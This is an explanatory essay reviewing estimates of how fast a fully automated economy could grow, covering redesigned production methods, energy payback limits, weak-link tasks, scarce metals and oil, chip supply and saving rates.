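Some improvements would need no new technology. Managers chose the methods used in 2017 for an economy in which workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and capital valuable, because any machine could be used to build more machines. In Part 3, Binder asks how fast the American economy could grow if it chose its methods to suit those conditions, using only techniques companies use now or have used before.

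The simplest change is to stop building things for human workers. Leaving out offices saves the most, followed by the services that manage and administer human staff. Binder also lowers the estimated cost of vehicles and factory buildings by a tenth, because machines would not need cabs, bathrooms or locker rooms.

Better management would raise productivity only modestly. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only a third of this gap to things AGI could fix, such as poor management and unskilled staff, and the rest to location, pricing and measurement errors. Fixing them would raise productivity by little more than a tenth, and he assumes that half of this gain comes from saving labour, which would already be cheap. Forethought's guess is far higher, that AI control would make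 factories two to four times as productive.

Equipment could also be less durable. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, while a flimsier one that does the same work costs $80 and lasts ten. The following table shows the yearly cost of tying up the money plus the yearly cost of wear.

| | Durable machine | Flimsy machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wear per year | $3.33 | $8 |
| Total at 5% interest | $8.33 | $12 |
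| Total at 100% interest | $103.33 | $88 |

The durable machine is the better buy at today's interest rates, but the flimsy one is better in an economy where the extra $20 could earn another $20 within the year. Binder points out that if an economy doubled every year, it would grow more than a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would be a negligible part of industry for almost all of its working life.

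The last change is to use more labour and less equipment, which in many industries means going back to older methods. Since 1947, American manufacturers have mostly progressed by replacing workers with machinery. This raised output per worker but also capital per unit of output, and an automated economy's growth depends on the latter. Binder finds that if labour had been free, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017.

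To see why, imagine two steel mills with the same output. The old one has $1 million of equipment and 50 workers, and the new one has $3 million of equipment and five workers. At $70,000 a worker, the new mill saves $3.15 million a year in wages, so its extra $2 million of equipment is a bargain. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do the work for about 8% of today's wages. The new mill would then save only about $250,000 a year, while an economy doubling every year could earn $1.4 million by investing the $2 million elsewhere. (The prices and quantities of equipment here are invented.)

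Binder tested this with official input-output tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He treated each year's economy as an island that had robots and computers from 2017 but otherwise had to use its own period's methods. A 1972 aluminium smelter, for example, also needed 1972 builders and lawyers. The islands could trade up to 97 goods that had changed little enough to compare, and he used a computer to find the cheapest source for each. Most heavy materials came from the oldest economies, and most machinery came from the 1987 one.

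| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without space and services for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also with older methods, for goods measured in physical units | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| All four changes, with older methods for all 97 goods | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

All of these rates include construction delays and assume that the economy reinvests everything. Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The next table ranks the changes from best to worst supported. Binder is most confident about removing things built for people, and considers short-lived equipment more uncertain than better management.

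| Change | Evidence for it | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Removing space and services for people | Official records of offices and business services | How much legal and accounting work an AI-run firm would still need |
| Older, labour-heavy methods | Factories really used them | Comparisons over time are poor for machinery and other goods that have changed |
| Better management | Measured differences between plants | How much of the gap AI could close |
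| Short-lived equipment | Sound economic reasoning | An AI model, Claude, estimated how far engineers could cut each kind of equipment, with no test data |

The second-place ranking of the older methods applies only to goods such as steel and electricity, which Binder can compare by the tonne or kilowatt-hour. The older methods also make the economy more dependent on capable robots. An older mill that employs 50 people has more kinds of manual work than a newer one that employs five, and robots still fail at many such jobs. If robots remained clumsy at some of this work, the newer mill might be the better choice despite its extra machinery.

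Binder has not recalculated the effect of scarcer minerals for these faster economies, so this result is less complete than his one-year estimate for 2017 methods. However, a doubling time of seven to ten months requires only the better-supported changes.

### Energy payback as a speed limit

Better technology could speed up growth further, but every machine takes energy to make. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than 10% a day, even if nothing else limits it, because it wouldn't have enough energy to make more panels any faster.

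Every industry has a similar limit. A steelworks has to produce as much steel as its own buildings and machines contain, plus the steel that its suppliers use. In Part 4 of the series, Binder calculates how long this takes across American industry and finds that the limits are tightest for energy.

| Industry | Payback time with present energy sources | Payback time with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
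| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

If industry ran entirely on electricity from today's solar farms, the whole economy could grow at a rate of at most 0.48 a year, doubling every 17 months. With the present mix of fuels, the limit is 1.15 a year. The limit for the whole economy is lower than for any single industry because each industry's limit counts only its own product. A steelworks has to make as much steel as went into building it, but it also needs electricity, concrete and machine tools.

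Solar power has a long payback time partly because manufacturers build panels to last about 25 years. Much of a panel's mass protects it from decades of weather. An economy that doubled every few months would have little use for this durability, since panels more than a year old would supply only a small share of its electricity.

### Solar panels that last a year

Binder therefore designed a solar power system to last one year and contain as little material as possible. Its panels resemble the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over soil. They weigh about 100 grams per square metre, and robots would roll them out and fix them to the ground with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, produce the electricity. Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. Batteries made mostly of iron ore store energy for the night, and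 aluminium cables carry the power 1,000 kilometres.

This system takes about 0.9 megajoules to make for each watt of average power. One watt is one joule per second, so the system takes 900,000 seconds, or a little over ten days, to produce the energy used to make it. The panel and the batteries each account for less than a fifth of that energy. Almost two-thirds goes into wiring, power converters and the long transmission line. Without long-distance transmission, producing the energy would take about four days, and with a 3,000-kilometre line it would take 28.

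The ten days leave out the energy used to build the factories that make the system. In a fast-growing economy most of those factories are new, so they have not yet produced much to spread that energy over. An aluminium smelting pot, for example, embodies 2.6 terajoules, and the aluminium it makes in a year embodies 62, so the pot has to run for 16 days before its aluminium embodies as much energy as the pot does. If the economy doubles in about that time, counting the pot nearly doubles the energy needed for each tonne of aluminium.

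Binder made this calculation for 36 processes. The combined result is a payback time, in days, of 10.4 + 154g, where g is the daily growth rate. The term 154g is the contribution of the factories, which rises as growth speeds up. At the fastest possible rate, g multiplied by the payback time equals 1:

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or 20 a year, which means doubling in 13 days. Adding the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the minimum doubling time to 16 days.

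| Included in the calculation | Maximum growth per year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power system | 35 | 7 days |
| Factories to make it | 20 | 13 days |
| Processing and building delays as well | 16 | 16 days |
| Factories with today's amounts of equipment, no delays | 7.8 | 32 days |

The sixteen-day figure is only a limit on how fast energy supply could grow. If energy were free and all other technology stayed the same, the economy in Binder's model would still grow at a continuous rate of only about 150% a year, doubling every five and a half months. To get near the energy limit, engineers would have to speed up machine tools, vehicles, chips and robots to a similar degree. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but is less sure about complex machines, which have much longer supply chains.

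Several parts of the design also remain unproven:

- Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory. The design needs about 25% from whole panels, made in enormous quantities and able to survive a year outdoors under thin plastic.
- A catalyst in the iron batteries has to last a year, but researchers have only shown that it lasts for hundreds of hours. A simpler catalyst would waste somewhat more energy.
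- Claude estimated the materials and building times for the factories. Most would take two to three weeks to build, far less than any comparable plant today. The delivery vehicles would have to pass 19 times as much energy through each unit of equipment as today's trucking industry does.
- The calculation assumes plenty of capable robots, and factories that stand close together and hold almost no stock.

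The estimate is fairly robust to some of these. Doubling in about a month would still be possible if factories had as much equipment as today's. In the designs Binder considered, it would also be possible with a 12-day delay at every link in the supply chain. But a panel that fell apart after a few weeks would undermine the whole approach.

Growth at this speed also couldn't last long. Covering all the world's land with these panels would supply about 6,000 trillion watts, roughly 330 times present energy use. An economy doubling every 16 days would reach that limit in four and a half months.

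### Whether smaller machines copy themselves faster

Geometry gives a simple reason to expect nanotechnology, the third of Forethought's stages, to be fast. Suppose every part of a machine shrinks to a tenth of its length while its tools move at the same speed. The machine now has a thousandth of its original mass. Material flows through an opening with a hundredth of the area, so the machine processes a hundredth as much per hour. It can therefore process its own mass in a tenth of the time.

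One engineer applied this to a small machine shop that makes its own tools. With machines at a fifth of normal size, the estimated doubling time was about five weeks, and shrinking the machines shortened the doubling time more than any other change. The small machines could multiply first and then build larger ones, so the economy would not be limited to miniature machines.

The argument works best for cutting and moving things. The same engineer listed exceptions, including ovens, electric motors and anything that depends on the spread of heat. Small parts are also harder to make because they need smaller tolerances. Most importantly, turning a kilogram of ore into metal takes the same chemical energy in a small furnace as in a large one. Shrinking the machines doesn't remove the energy limit unless it also reduces the material in the power supply.

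A tiny machine has a lot of surface for its mass, so it can absorb materials and lose heat quickly. Crowding would remove some of this advantage. When billions are packed together, the ones in the middle have to exchange heat and materials through their neighbours, so the pile behaves more like one large object. Each machine would also have to carry its own equipment for copying itself, as a cell does. An excavator doesn't need to, because a factory builds it.

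The evidence that anyone could build such machines is thin. The best-known technical case is Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992), which describes machinery that assembles products from individual molecules. Rintamaki's *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* finds the mathematics sound enough to be interesting, though the machines might be slower or weaker than the book suggests, and counts only a handful of relevant published experiments. One possible route is to use designed proteins as parts of molecular machines. *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* argues that deep learning has made proteins much easier to design, but it offers this as a warning of what might come, and designing proteins is still far from building a working factory.

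### What living things prove

Some living things can copy themselves in days or even hours, and Forethought uses them to estimate how fast an industrial explosion could eventually get. It sets bacteria aside because they may be too simple to rebuild an industrial economy, and looks at animals whose brains let them respond to their surroundings. Fruit fly populations can double in days, but the flies are weak and have little intelligence, so Forethought uses rats as a more conservative example. From these animals, it suggests that the number of robots might double in as little as days or weeks.

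| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | What it grows from |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing bacteria | Hours | Dissolved nutrients |
| Duckweed | 1.3 to 4.5 days | Light, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals |
| Fruit flies | Days | Fruit and yeast |
| Rats | About six weeks | Plants and other animals |

An animal's food already contains most of the complex molecules it needs, an advantage that a self-sufficient industry would lack. By one rough estimate, turning food into new tissue takes about 1 megajoule per kilogram, while making industrial equipment from rock takes about 100. In the terms engineers use for self-copying factories, a rat has low closure, meaning that it relies on outside sources for much of what it needs to copy itself. Its six-week doubling time does not count the fields that grow its food.

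Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, is a better comparison because it makes its own food. It shows that a system can gather energy, build complex molecules and copy itself within days. But nearly all of the plant absorbs light or nutrients, and it needs no trunk or deep roots. The water supplies dissolved minerals, so the plant doesn't have to crush ore or melt metal. Some microscopic algae double faster, in a couple of hours, for similar reasons.

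No organism makes steel, chips or power lines. Forethought suggests that fast-copying machines could multiply first and then switch to building more complex equipment, either by following built-in rules or by taking instructions from AI. An embryo does something similar when its cells divide and then specialise. But the switch from copying to building is the step that biology supports least, because a body contains only what its own cells can make at body temperature, while an industrial economy also needs furnaces and large, rigid structures.

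Binder's energy calculation suggests that doubling would still take weeks if such machines needed power at night and drew it from distant solar fields, because they would require the same batteries and cables as larger machines. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of battery can store, and the resistance of metal determines how thick a cable has to be. Machines that did everything where they gathered their energy could do without most of this equipment. The thickness of their solar panels would then limit how fast they could double, and on energy grounds alone Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

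## What one missing task or input does to growth

Binder's growth rates assume that machines can do every job in the supply chain and that every material stays available. If one job still needs people, or one material runs short, growth may slow a little, pause for some years or stop altogether. The outcome depends mainly on whether something else can replace what is missing.

### One task in twenty

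Suppose that making a robot takes 20 tasks and that every robot needs all of them. Extra welding can't make up for missing wiring, so the slowest task sets the number of finished robots:

Y = min(X₁, X₂, …, X₂₀)

Y is output, and each X is how much of one task people or machines complete. Economists call the slow tasks weak links.

A company has 100 workers, five on each of 20 tasks, who make 100 robots a month. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and can do as much of each as the company wants. If the other 95 workers all move to the last task, it has 100 people instead of five, and output rises to 2,000 robots a month. That is a 20-fold increase, or 4.3 doublings. Output then stays at 2,000, however many machines the company adds, until engineers automate the last task or people get faster at it.

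If the last task takes years of training and none of the 95 workers have it, the company saves their wages but still makes only 100 robots a month. If ten of the 95 can switch to that task, output triples, which is 1.6 doublings.

In practice, tasks can partly replace one another. A factory short of electricians, for example, can redesign its product to need less wiring. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily this works. It is zero in the robot example and 1 in the textbook formula in which capital earns a third of income. For values in between, and leaving out a constant, the production function is:

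Y = (X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + X₂₀^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent on each task is negative. If machines do an unlimited amount of a task, its term shrinks to zero and the other tasks determine output. The table shows how far output can rise if machines do an unlimited amount of 19 out of 20 tasks.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | No workers can switch | All workers switch |
|---|---|---|
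| 0 | No increase | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

The middle column uses the formula 20^(σ/(1−σ)), from Jones and Tonetti. The last column uses 20^(1/(1−σ)), which follows from a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In every row, full switching multiplies the gain by 20.

Binder argues that, with σ at zero and full switching, industry could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He adds that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then. His other estimates suggest they would have roughly ten years to do so, since the first two doublings take between six and seven years and later ones about 20 months each if owners reinvest half of output.

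A task that only people can do caps the level of output until machines can do it. The height of the cap depends as much on whether other workers can retrain for the remaining tasks as on how many tasks remain. If the last jobs are unskilled, the cap is far above today's output, but if only a few thousand specialists can do them, industry could reach the cap almost immediately.

### Why economists expect weak links to slow growth

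Aghion and his co-authors asked how growth could have stayed steady through 150 years of automation. Their answer builds on an observation the economist William Baumol made in the 1960s. As machines make some goods cheap, a larger share of spending goes to work that improves slowly, such as teaching. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

In their model, growth is steady if engineers automate a constant share of the remaining human tasks each year. Calling that share θ, output per person eventually grows at:

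θ/(1 − σ)

With σ at 0.3, automating 1.4% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2%, about the American average over the past 150 years. By the same formula, to sustain an industrial explosion at a continuous growth rate of 59% a year, the lower end of Binder's main estimate, engineers would have to automate about a third of the remaining tasks every year. Industry would also have to build machines fast enough to do those tasks.

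Jones and Tonetti apply this reasoning to American data, with σ at 0.3. They calculate that GDP would rise by less than 1% if infinitely productive machines did all the work now done by software, which is about 2% of the economy. It would rise by less than 20% if such machines did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy. These calculations hold the amount of all other work fixed, so they match the middle column of the table. The gain would be larger if former office workers moved into factories.

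Their model of the future also lets automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. They run it with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

| Machines improve as fast as | Growth of income per person | Effect on income |
|---|---|---|
| They have across American business | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 13% above the old trend in 2060 |
| They have in the computer industry | Over 6% a year by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

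In the slower scenario, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether 3% of tasks always need people or machines eventually do everything. The cap imposed by those tasks starts to matter only when the economy gets close to it. Past growth is therefore poor evidence of whether a permanent weak link exists.

Charles Jones (2026) makes the argument without equations in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. He expects growth to accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

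The historical measurements behind the simulations are uncertain. To find out when machines took over each task, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks in each industry and date their automation, a step they call "heroic". When they halve the resulting automation rate, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 across American business. (Both figures are lower bounds.)

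### Replies to the weak-link argument

The simulations assume that new ideas improve machines at every task together. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at the tasks holding them back. In the robot example, a machine that did the last task would be worth more than any improvement to the other 19. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which machines learn from data. In that model, when tasks can't easily replace one another, companies put more of their capital into the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps advancing.

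A very high cost of automation wouldn't keep a bottleneck task in human hands for long either. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes tasks that machines could do at enormous cost from tasks that they can't do at any price. People can keep doing the expensive tasks while computing power is limited, but if it grows without limit, they keep only the essential physical work that can't be automated at all. As the rest of industry expands, each extra hour of the missing task becomes more valuable, so a robot that was once a bad investment eventually pays for itself.

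Coey also notes that the model is based on data from decades in which software could not act as a worker. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects earlier automation and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, far above Jones's fastest scenario. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if tasks are automated fast enough. In one of their simulations, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors.

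These replies show that weak links need not last, but none measures how quickly companies could remove one. Jones and Tonetti's own model also produces explosive growth if machines take over every task, but they disagree with Binder about how soon that would happen and what to measure.

Which weak links matter depends on whether growth is measured by GDP or by industrial output. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include running a kindergarten, caring for a patient with dementia, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. All of these count towards GDP, but only the rewiring resembles work that a steelworks or a robot factory depends on. An economy could be short of kindergarten teachers and still double its steel output every year. An industrial explosion depends on fewer tasks, but they include the repair and construction work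 that robots do badly.

### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

Ajeya Cotra expects AI that needs no human labour to exist within ten years, and Timothy B. Lee expects it in about fifty. Both forecasts depend on the last few tasks on that list. Lee also sees a 10% or 20% chance that such AI will never exist.

Lee expects companies to stop short of full automation because automating the last step is rarely profitable. In an example Cotra and Lee discuss, a robot bolted to a factory floor does most of a job while a person brings it the parts. Replacing that person would require a walking robot, which would be much more complicated and harder to repair. Lee thinks companies will usually automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest, and then expand the whole system. By Binder's arithmetic, this would still allow a 20- to 100-fold expansion if people could move freely between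 jobs.

They can't always do so, as Lee's example of a mine in Chile shows. Suppose robots do 99% of the work at a mine with 20 jobs. The remaining work would occupy one person for a fifth of the time, but someone has to be nearby whenever a robot gets stuck. The number of people needed then depends more on the number of sites than on the hours of work left. Larger sites would help, and so would robots that could wait safely for a travelling repair crew.

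Lee guesses that an AI-run civilisation would need tens of millions of people, which would leave considerable room for growth. If 30 million could keep industry going at its present size, the world's roughly 330 million manufacturing workers could support 11 times as much, or about three and a half doublings. But Lee also says the number might be in the hundreds of millions, which would leave almost no room. Cotra's figure of a few thousand would remove labour as a practical limit.

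They also disagree about whether money would solve the problem of tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of experienced workers. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, suggested that automating a Taiwanese chip plant would be hugely profitable. Lee wasn't sure, because the owner would save some salaries but might not get any more chips from the same machines. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more plants. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, already can't meet demand for AI chips, and attempts to build plants in the United States have run short of trained workers.

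Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but questioned whether automating routine work would help if the real shortage is of Taiwanese experts whose knowledge is hard to pass on. The weak-link model supports Cotra here, since a shortage of experts makes each one more valuable and gives companies more reason to record what they do. But the model doesn't show that the recordings would be enough to train an AI.

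Both named evidence from the next two or three years that would change their minds.

| | Evidence for an earlier date | Evidence for a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Better robot hands, rising humanoid production and fewer human tasks at each stage of making AI hardware | No progress in general-purpose robotics, or no increase in automation along the supply chain |
| Lee | A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, especially cheap, reliable ones that are easy to repair | Rapid progress in robotics while companies build very few humanoids |

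Lee treats humanoids as the main signal because a company would buy one only if it wanted to replace the person who does the odd jobs around other machines. Cotra would also count specialised machines. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain behind AI and track how many people it depends on. She guesses the number is tens of millions today.

The evidence since then is mixed by Lee's standard. Humanoid production more than tripled in 2026, but only 13% of shipments in the first half of the year went to manufacturing, and makers have published little about how often their robots break down. Rising sales to entertainers and laboratories don't show that humanoids can take over the last 1% of factory work.

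### Metals from poorer ores

Full automation would not remove every constraint on growth. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics have limited power stations to modest gains in efficiency. Slow efficiency gains would not necessarily prevent an industrial explosion, because industry can also build more power stations. A natural resource becomes a problem when scarcity makes additional plants much more expensive or impossible to build.

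Miners take the richest ores first. If a tonne of rock contains half as much metal, a mine must dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so it needs about twice as much equipment. Smelting costs change little, because mills first concentrate the ore to a standard metal content.

Copper is the most important case. Average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all of the 800 million tonnes that people have ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take roughly another 800 million tonnes. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that this would bring the ore down to about 0.37% copper, and that an economy ten times the size of today's would bring it down to 0.15%.

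Extracting copper from rock that contains less than about 0.1% copper takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting it from richer rock. In richer rock, copper forms separate mineral grains, which a mill can sort from the rest. In poorer rock, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary minerals, and extracting them requires breaking down the rock chemically.

The table shows Binder's estimates of how much more equipment miners and drillers would need for each tonne or barrel than they do today. The estimates assume no new technology and no switch to other materials.

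| Resource | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | Almost no change | Almost no change | At most 1.4 times |
| Copper | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| Nickel | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | Under 4 times |
| Coal | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| Natural gas | 1.3 times | About 2 times | 3 to 4 times |
| Oil | About 2 times | Not enough oil | Not enough oil |

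For copper, nickel, lead and zinc together, he expects the mining equipment needed per tonne to rise two- to threefold over the first several doublings. This would reduce his estimate of the growth rate from about 0.79 a year to 0.77. The effect is small because the fastest-growing economy uses mostly iron, which is plentiful, and because mining is only about 1% of output.

An input can be a small share of output and still be important, like the missing task in the robot example, which was a small share of the work. Metals differ from that task because industry can get more of them by spending more, and can often use substitutes. Aluminium, for example, can replace copper in cables and makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

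The magnets in robot motors contain small amounts of dysprosium, a rare metal that comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. A mine has to process 50 to 100 times as much of other rare earths to get it. Ferrite magnets contain no dysprosium, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so the motors would be heavier.

Opening a mine also takes time. One critic of Forethought's estimate cites an average of more than ten years for exploration and feasibility studies, then almost two for planning and permits and two and a half for construction. Someone defending the estimate replied that a three-year building time doesn't limit industry to doubling every three years. If the economy doubles annually, companies can start eight times as many mines in each three-year round as in the previous one.

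This works if they know where the ore is and begin early enough. The first round of mines would still arrive late, so mines are more likely to delay the start of an industrial explosion than to slow it permanently. Poorer ores lower the growth rate slightly. Copper may cap the economy at more than ten times its current size, but substituting aluminium would raise that cap for most uses.

### Why oil runs out first

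Builders can reuse copper from an old machine, but not the oil that went into making it. Binder estimates that the world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and that about 1,500 billion more are recoverable. He attributes roughly a third of past consumption, or 500 billion barrels, to constructing the buildings and equipment that exist today.

An economy four times as large needs three more copies of that capital. At 500 billion barrels each, they would use all 1,500 billion barrels that remain, leaving nothing for cars, aircraft or plastics. When Binder includes those other uses during the build-out, even one extra copy takes 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. Oil would therefore run short between one and two doublings, or within about seven years of full automation on his figures.

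The estimate of 500 billion barrels is a rough one, based on investment's share of GDP and an allowance for the extra energy that heavy industry uses. A commenter on Binder's analysis pointed out that some of the capital built with that oil has already worn out, and that steelmaking and power generation rely more on other fuels. Companies can also turn coal or natural gas into liquid fuel, though they would need many more plants. These factors might postpone the shortage, but probably by no more than a doubling or two.

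Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. There is enough coal for the economy to double many more times, but Binder expects burning it on that scale to be catastrophic for the climate.

Industry can run on electricity instead of fossil fuels. Electric motors waste much less energy than engines, so Binder assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel. In his model, replacing all fossil fuels raises demand for electricity by only 42%. The main cost is the equipment, because solar farms, wind turbines and batteries require more capital for each unit of electricity than today's power stations do.

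Binder's doubling time for an electrified economy, closer to two years than one, may be too short. His simple comparison allowed for only about four hours of battery storage, and he agreed with a reader who objected that a solar-based grid would need far more. Panels that took less energy to make or didn't last as long would shorten the doubling time, since the energy used to make panels limits how fast a solar economy can grow.

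Oil therefore limits only growth that depends on oil. An oil shortage lowers the growth rate of industry as a whole, and could also cause a delay if investors wait for high prices before building the new power supply. Sunlight sets the eventual limit on energy use, at hundreds of times the present level.

### Whether chips would hold everything up

Robots and AI workers both run on chips, and advanced chips come from one of the slowest supply chains in industry. You On AI Field Guide's *Semiconductor Supply Chain* says Intel's plants in Arizona take about four years to build. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026) reports that engineers then need 12 to 18 months to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. A company that starts a plant today may wait more than five years for its full output.

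*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that AI would still have to run real wafers to see which defects appear, because thousands of process steps interact in ways that engineers don't fully understand. A wafer spends about 90 days in an advanced plant, so 12 to 18 months allows only four to six complete rounds, one after another. An AI that learned more from each round, or ran more variations at once, could manage with fewer rounds, but each would still take time.

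Lithography machines are even scarcer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TBPN Digest reports that ASML makes roughly 50 a year and that each costs $350 million. Longport, a financial news service, reports that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects annual output of fewer than 100 machines to become the ultimate limit on AI computing after 2028.

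If ASML kept making the same number of lithography machines each year, each doubling of the world's stock would take longer than the last. For chip production to double every year, ASML's output would eventually have to double every year too, and so would the output of the suppliers who make its mirrors and lasers. If chip plants opened five years after construction began, and the number opening doubled every year, builders would have to start 32 plants for every one that opened.

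After Binder published Part 1, he and a commenter argued about whether advanced chips could limit growth. The commenter had thought that doubling chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital each year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, so industry could make up for long waits by building more chip plants. The commenter answered that this depends on whether huge spending can speed up a very complex industry. They suggested that chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first, but still thought chips were unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

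Binder conceded that he had not studied the question in detail and that his model could miss a chip shortage because it groups chips into a larger industry. This matters because his argument relies on cost, and a low cost doesn't make an input replaceable. If ASML's suppliers can't expand faster, paying them ten times as much only raises the price of their parts.

Extreme ultraviolet machines may be hard to multiply, but another commenter suggested that robots could run on older kinds of chip, which don't need them. Plants for those chips should be easier to copy, though designers would have to accept larger and less efficient processors.

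The amount of computing each robot needs matters even more. Binder's central estimate is that one advanced AI chip can control nearly four robots around the clock, so 20 million robots would need about 5 million chips. At the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, the robots would need a hundred times as many chips, though AI would then cost more than the workers it replaced. Binder accepts that such inefficient AI could seriously slow growth, but he expects its computing needs to fall quickly.

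Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, about as fast as the upper end of Binder's main estimate for the whole economy. This seems to support him, but growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, and much of it comes from better designs and from AI taking a larger share of chip production. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts growth in the whole chip market at only 11% a year after inflation, with low growth in sales of chipmaking equipment. At 11% a year, production takes more than six and a half years to double.

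Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, conclude that a shortage of skilled people will limit the growth of chip manufacturing over the next decade, though they consider a significant expansion plausible. They estimate that the industry is unlikely to provide more than 10^36 operations in total by 2034. That would be enough to run a trillion robots for about 30 years at 10^15 operations a second each, so this limit would not hold back the first robots. Capable AI would also be better suited to relieving a shortage of skilled people than any other shortage.

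A chip shortage would probably delay the first doublings if demand rose suddenly, because new plants take years to open. It could then lower the growth rate for as long as the stock of lithography machines grew more slowly than the rest of industry. It is unlikely to cap how large industry can become, since silicon is abundant and machines could in principle learn to make each part of the supply chain. The effect on the growth rate is the least certain of the three. Estimating it would require separating ASML and its suppliers from the broad machinery industry in Binder's tables and measuring how long each takes to double.

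## Who would reinvest, and what a lead would be worth

Even with plenty of chips, metals and energy, an automated economy can grow only as fast as its owners choose to reinvest. A steelworks can make girders for another steelworks or for a holiday resort, and only the first adds to growth. The saving rate is the share of output, after replacing worn-out capital, that goes into new capital instead of consumption. Binder assumes a saving rate of 100% to get the main growth rates of 59% to 95% a year.

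### How much owners would save

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also calculates growth with consumption included. He uses a standard model, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, of a planner who weighs consumption now against more consumption later:

g = (G − ρ)/η

G is the growth rate when the economy reinvests everything, and g is the growth rate the planner chooses. The discount rate, ρ, reflects impatience and the risk of a disaster before the investment pays off. The last term, η, measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. Most estimates lie between 1 and 2.

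Binder's example gives a doubling time of 2.2 years at emergency utilisation and 1.2 years with equipment running 168 hours a week. These results correspond to an η of about 1.5, a ρ of about 10% a year and a saving rate of 54% to 60%. The other rows below assume that growth falls in proportion to saving.

| Saving rate | Doubling time, emergency utilisation | Doubling time, 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
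| 100% | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| 54% to 60% (Binder's example) | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 25% | 4.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 10% | 12 years | 7 years |

So the saving rate matters more than the price of robots or the quality of copper ore. Owners' fear of war or confiscation could also slow growth. If it raised ρ to 30% a year, the doubling time at emergency utilisation would lengthen from 2.2 years to 3.6.

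Rivalry between countries, however, gives them a reason to reinvest more. Binder imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at 80% a year if they saved all their output. One does so, and the other saves half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. If it then starts to consume half its output as well, its total consumption catches up with the other country's after about 11 months.

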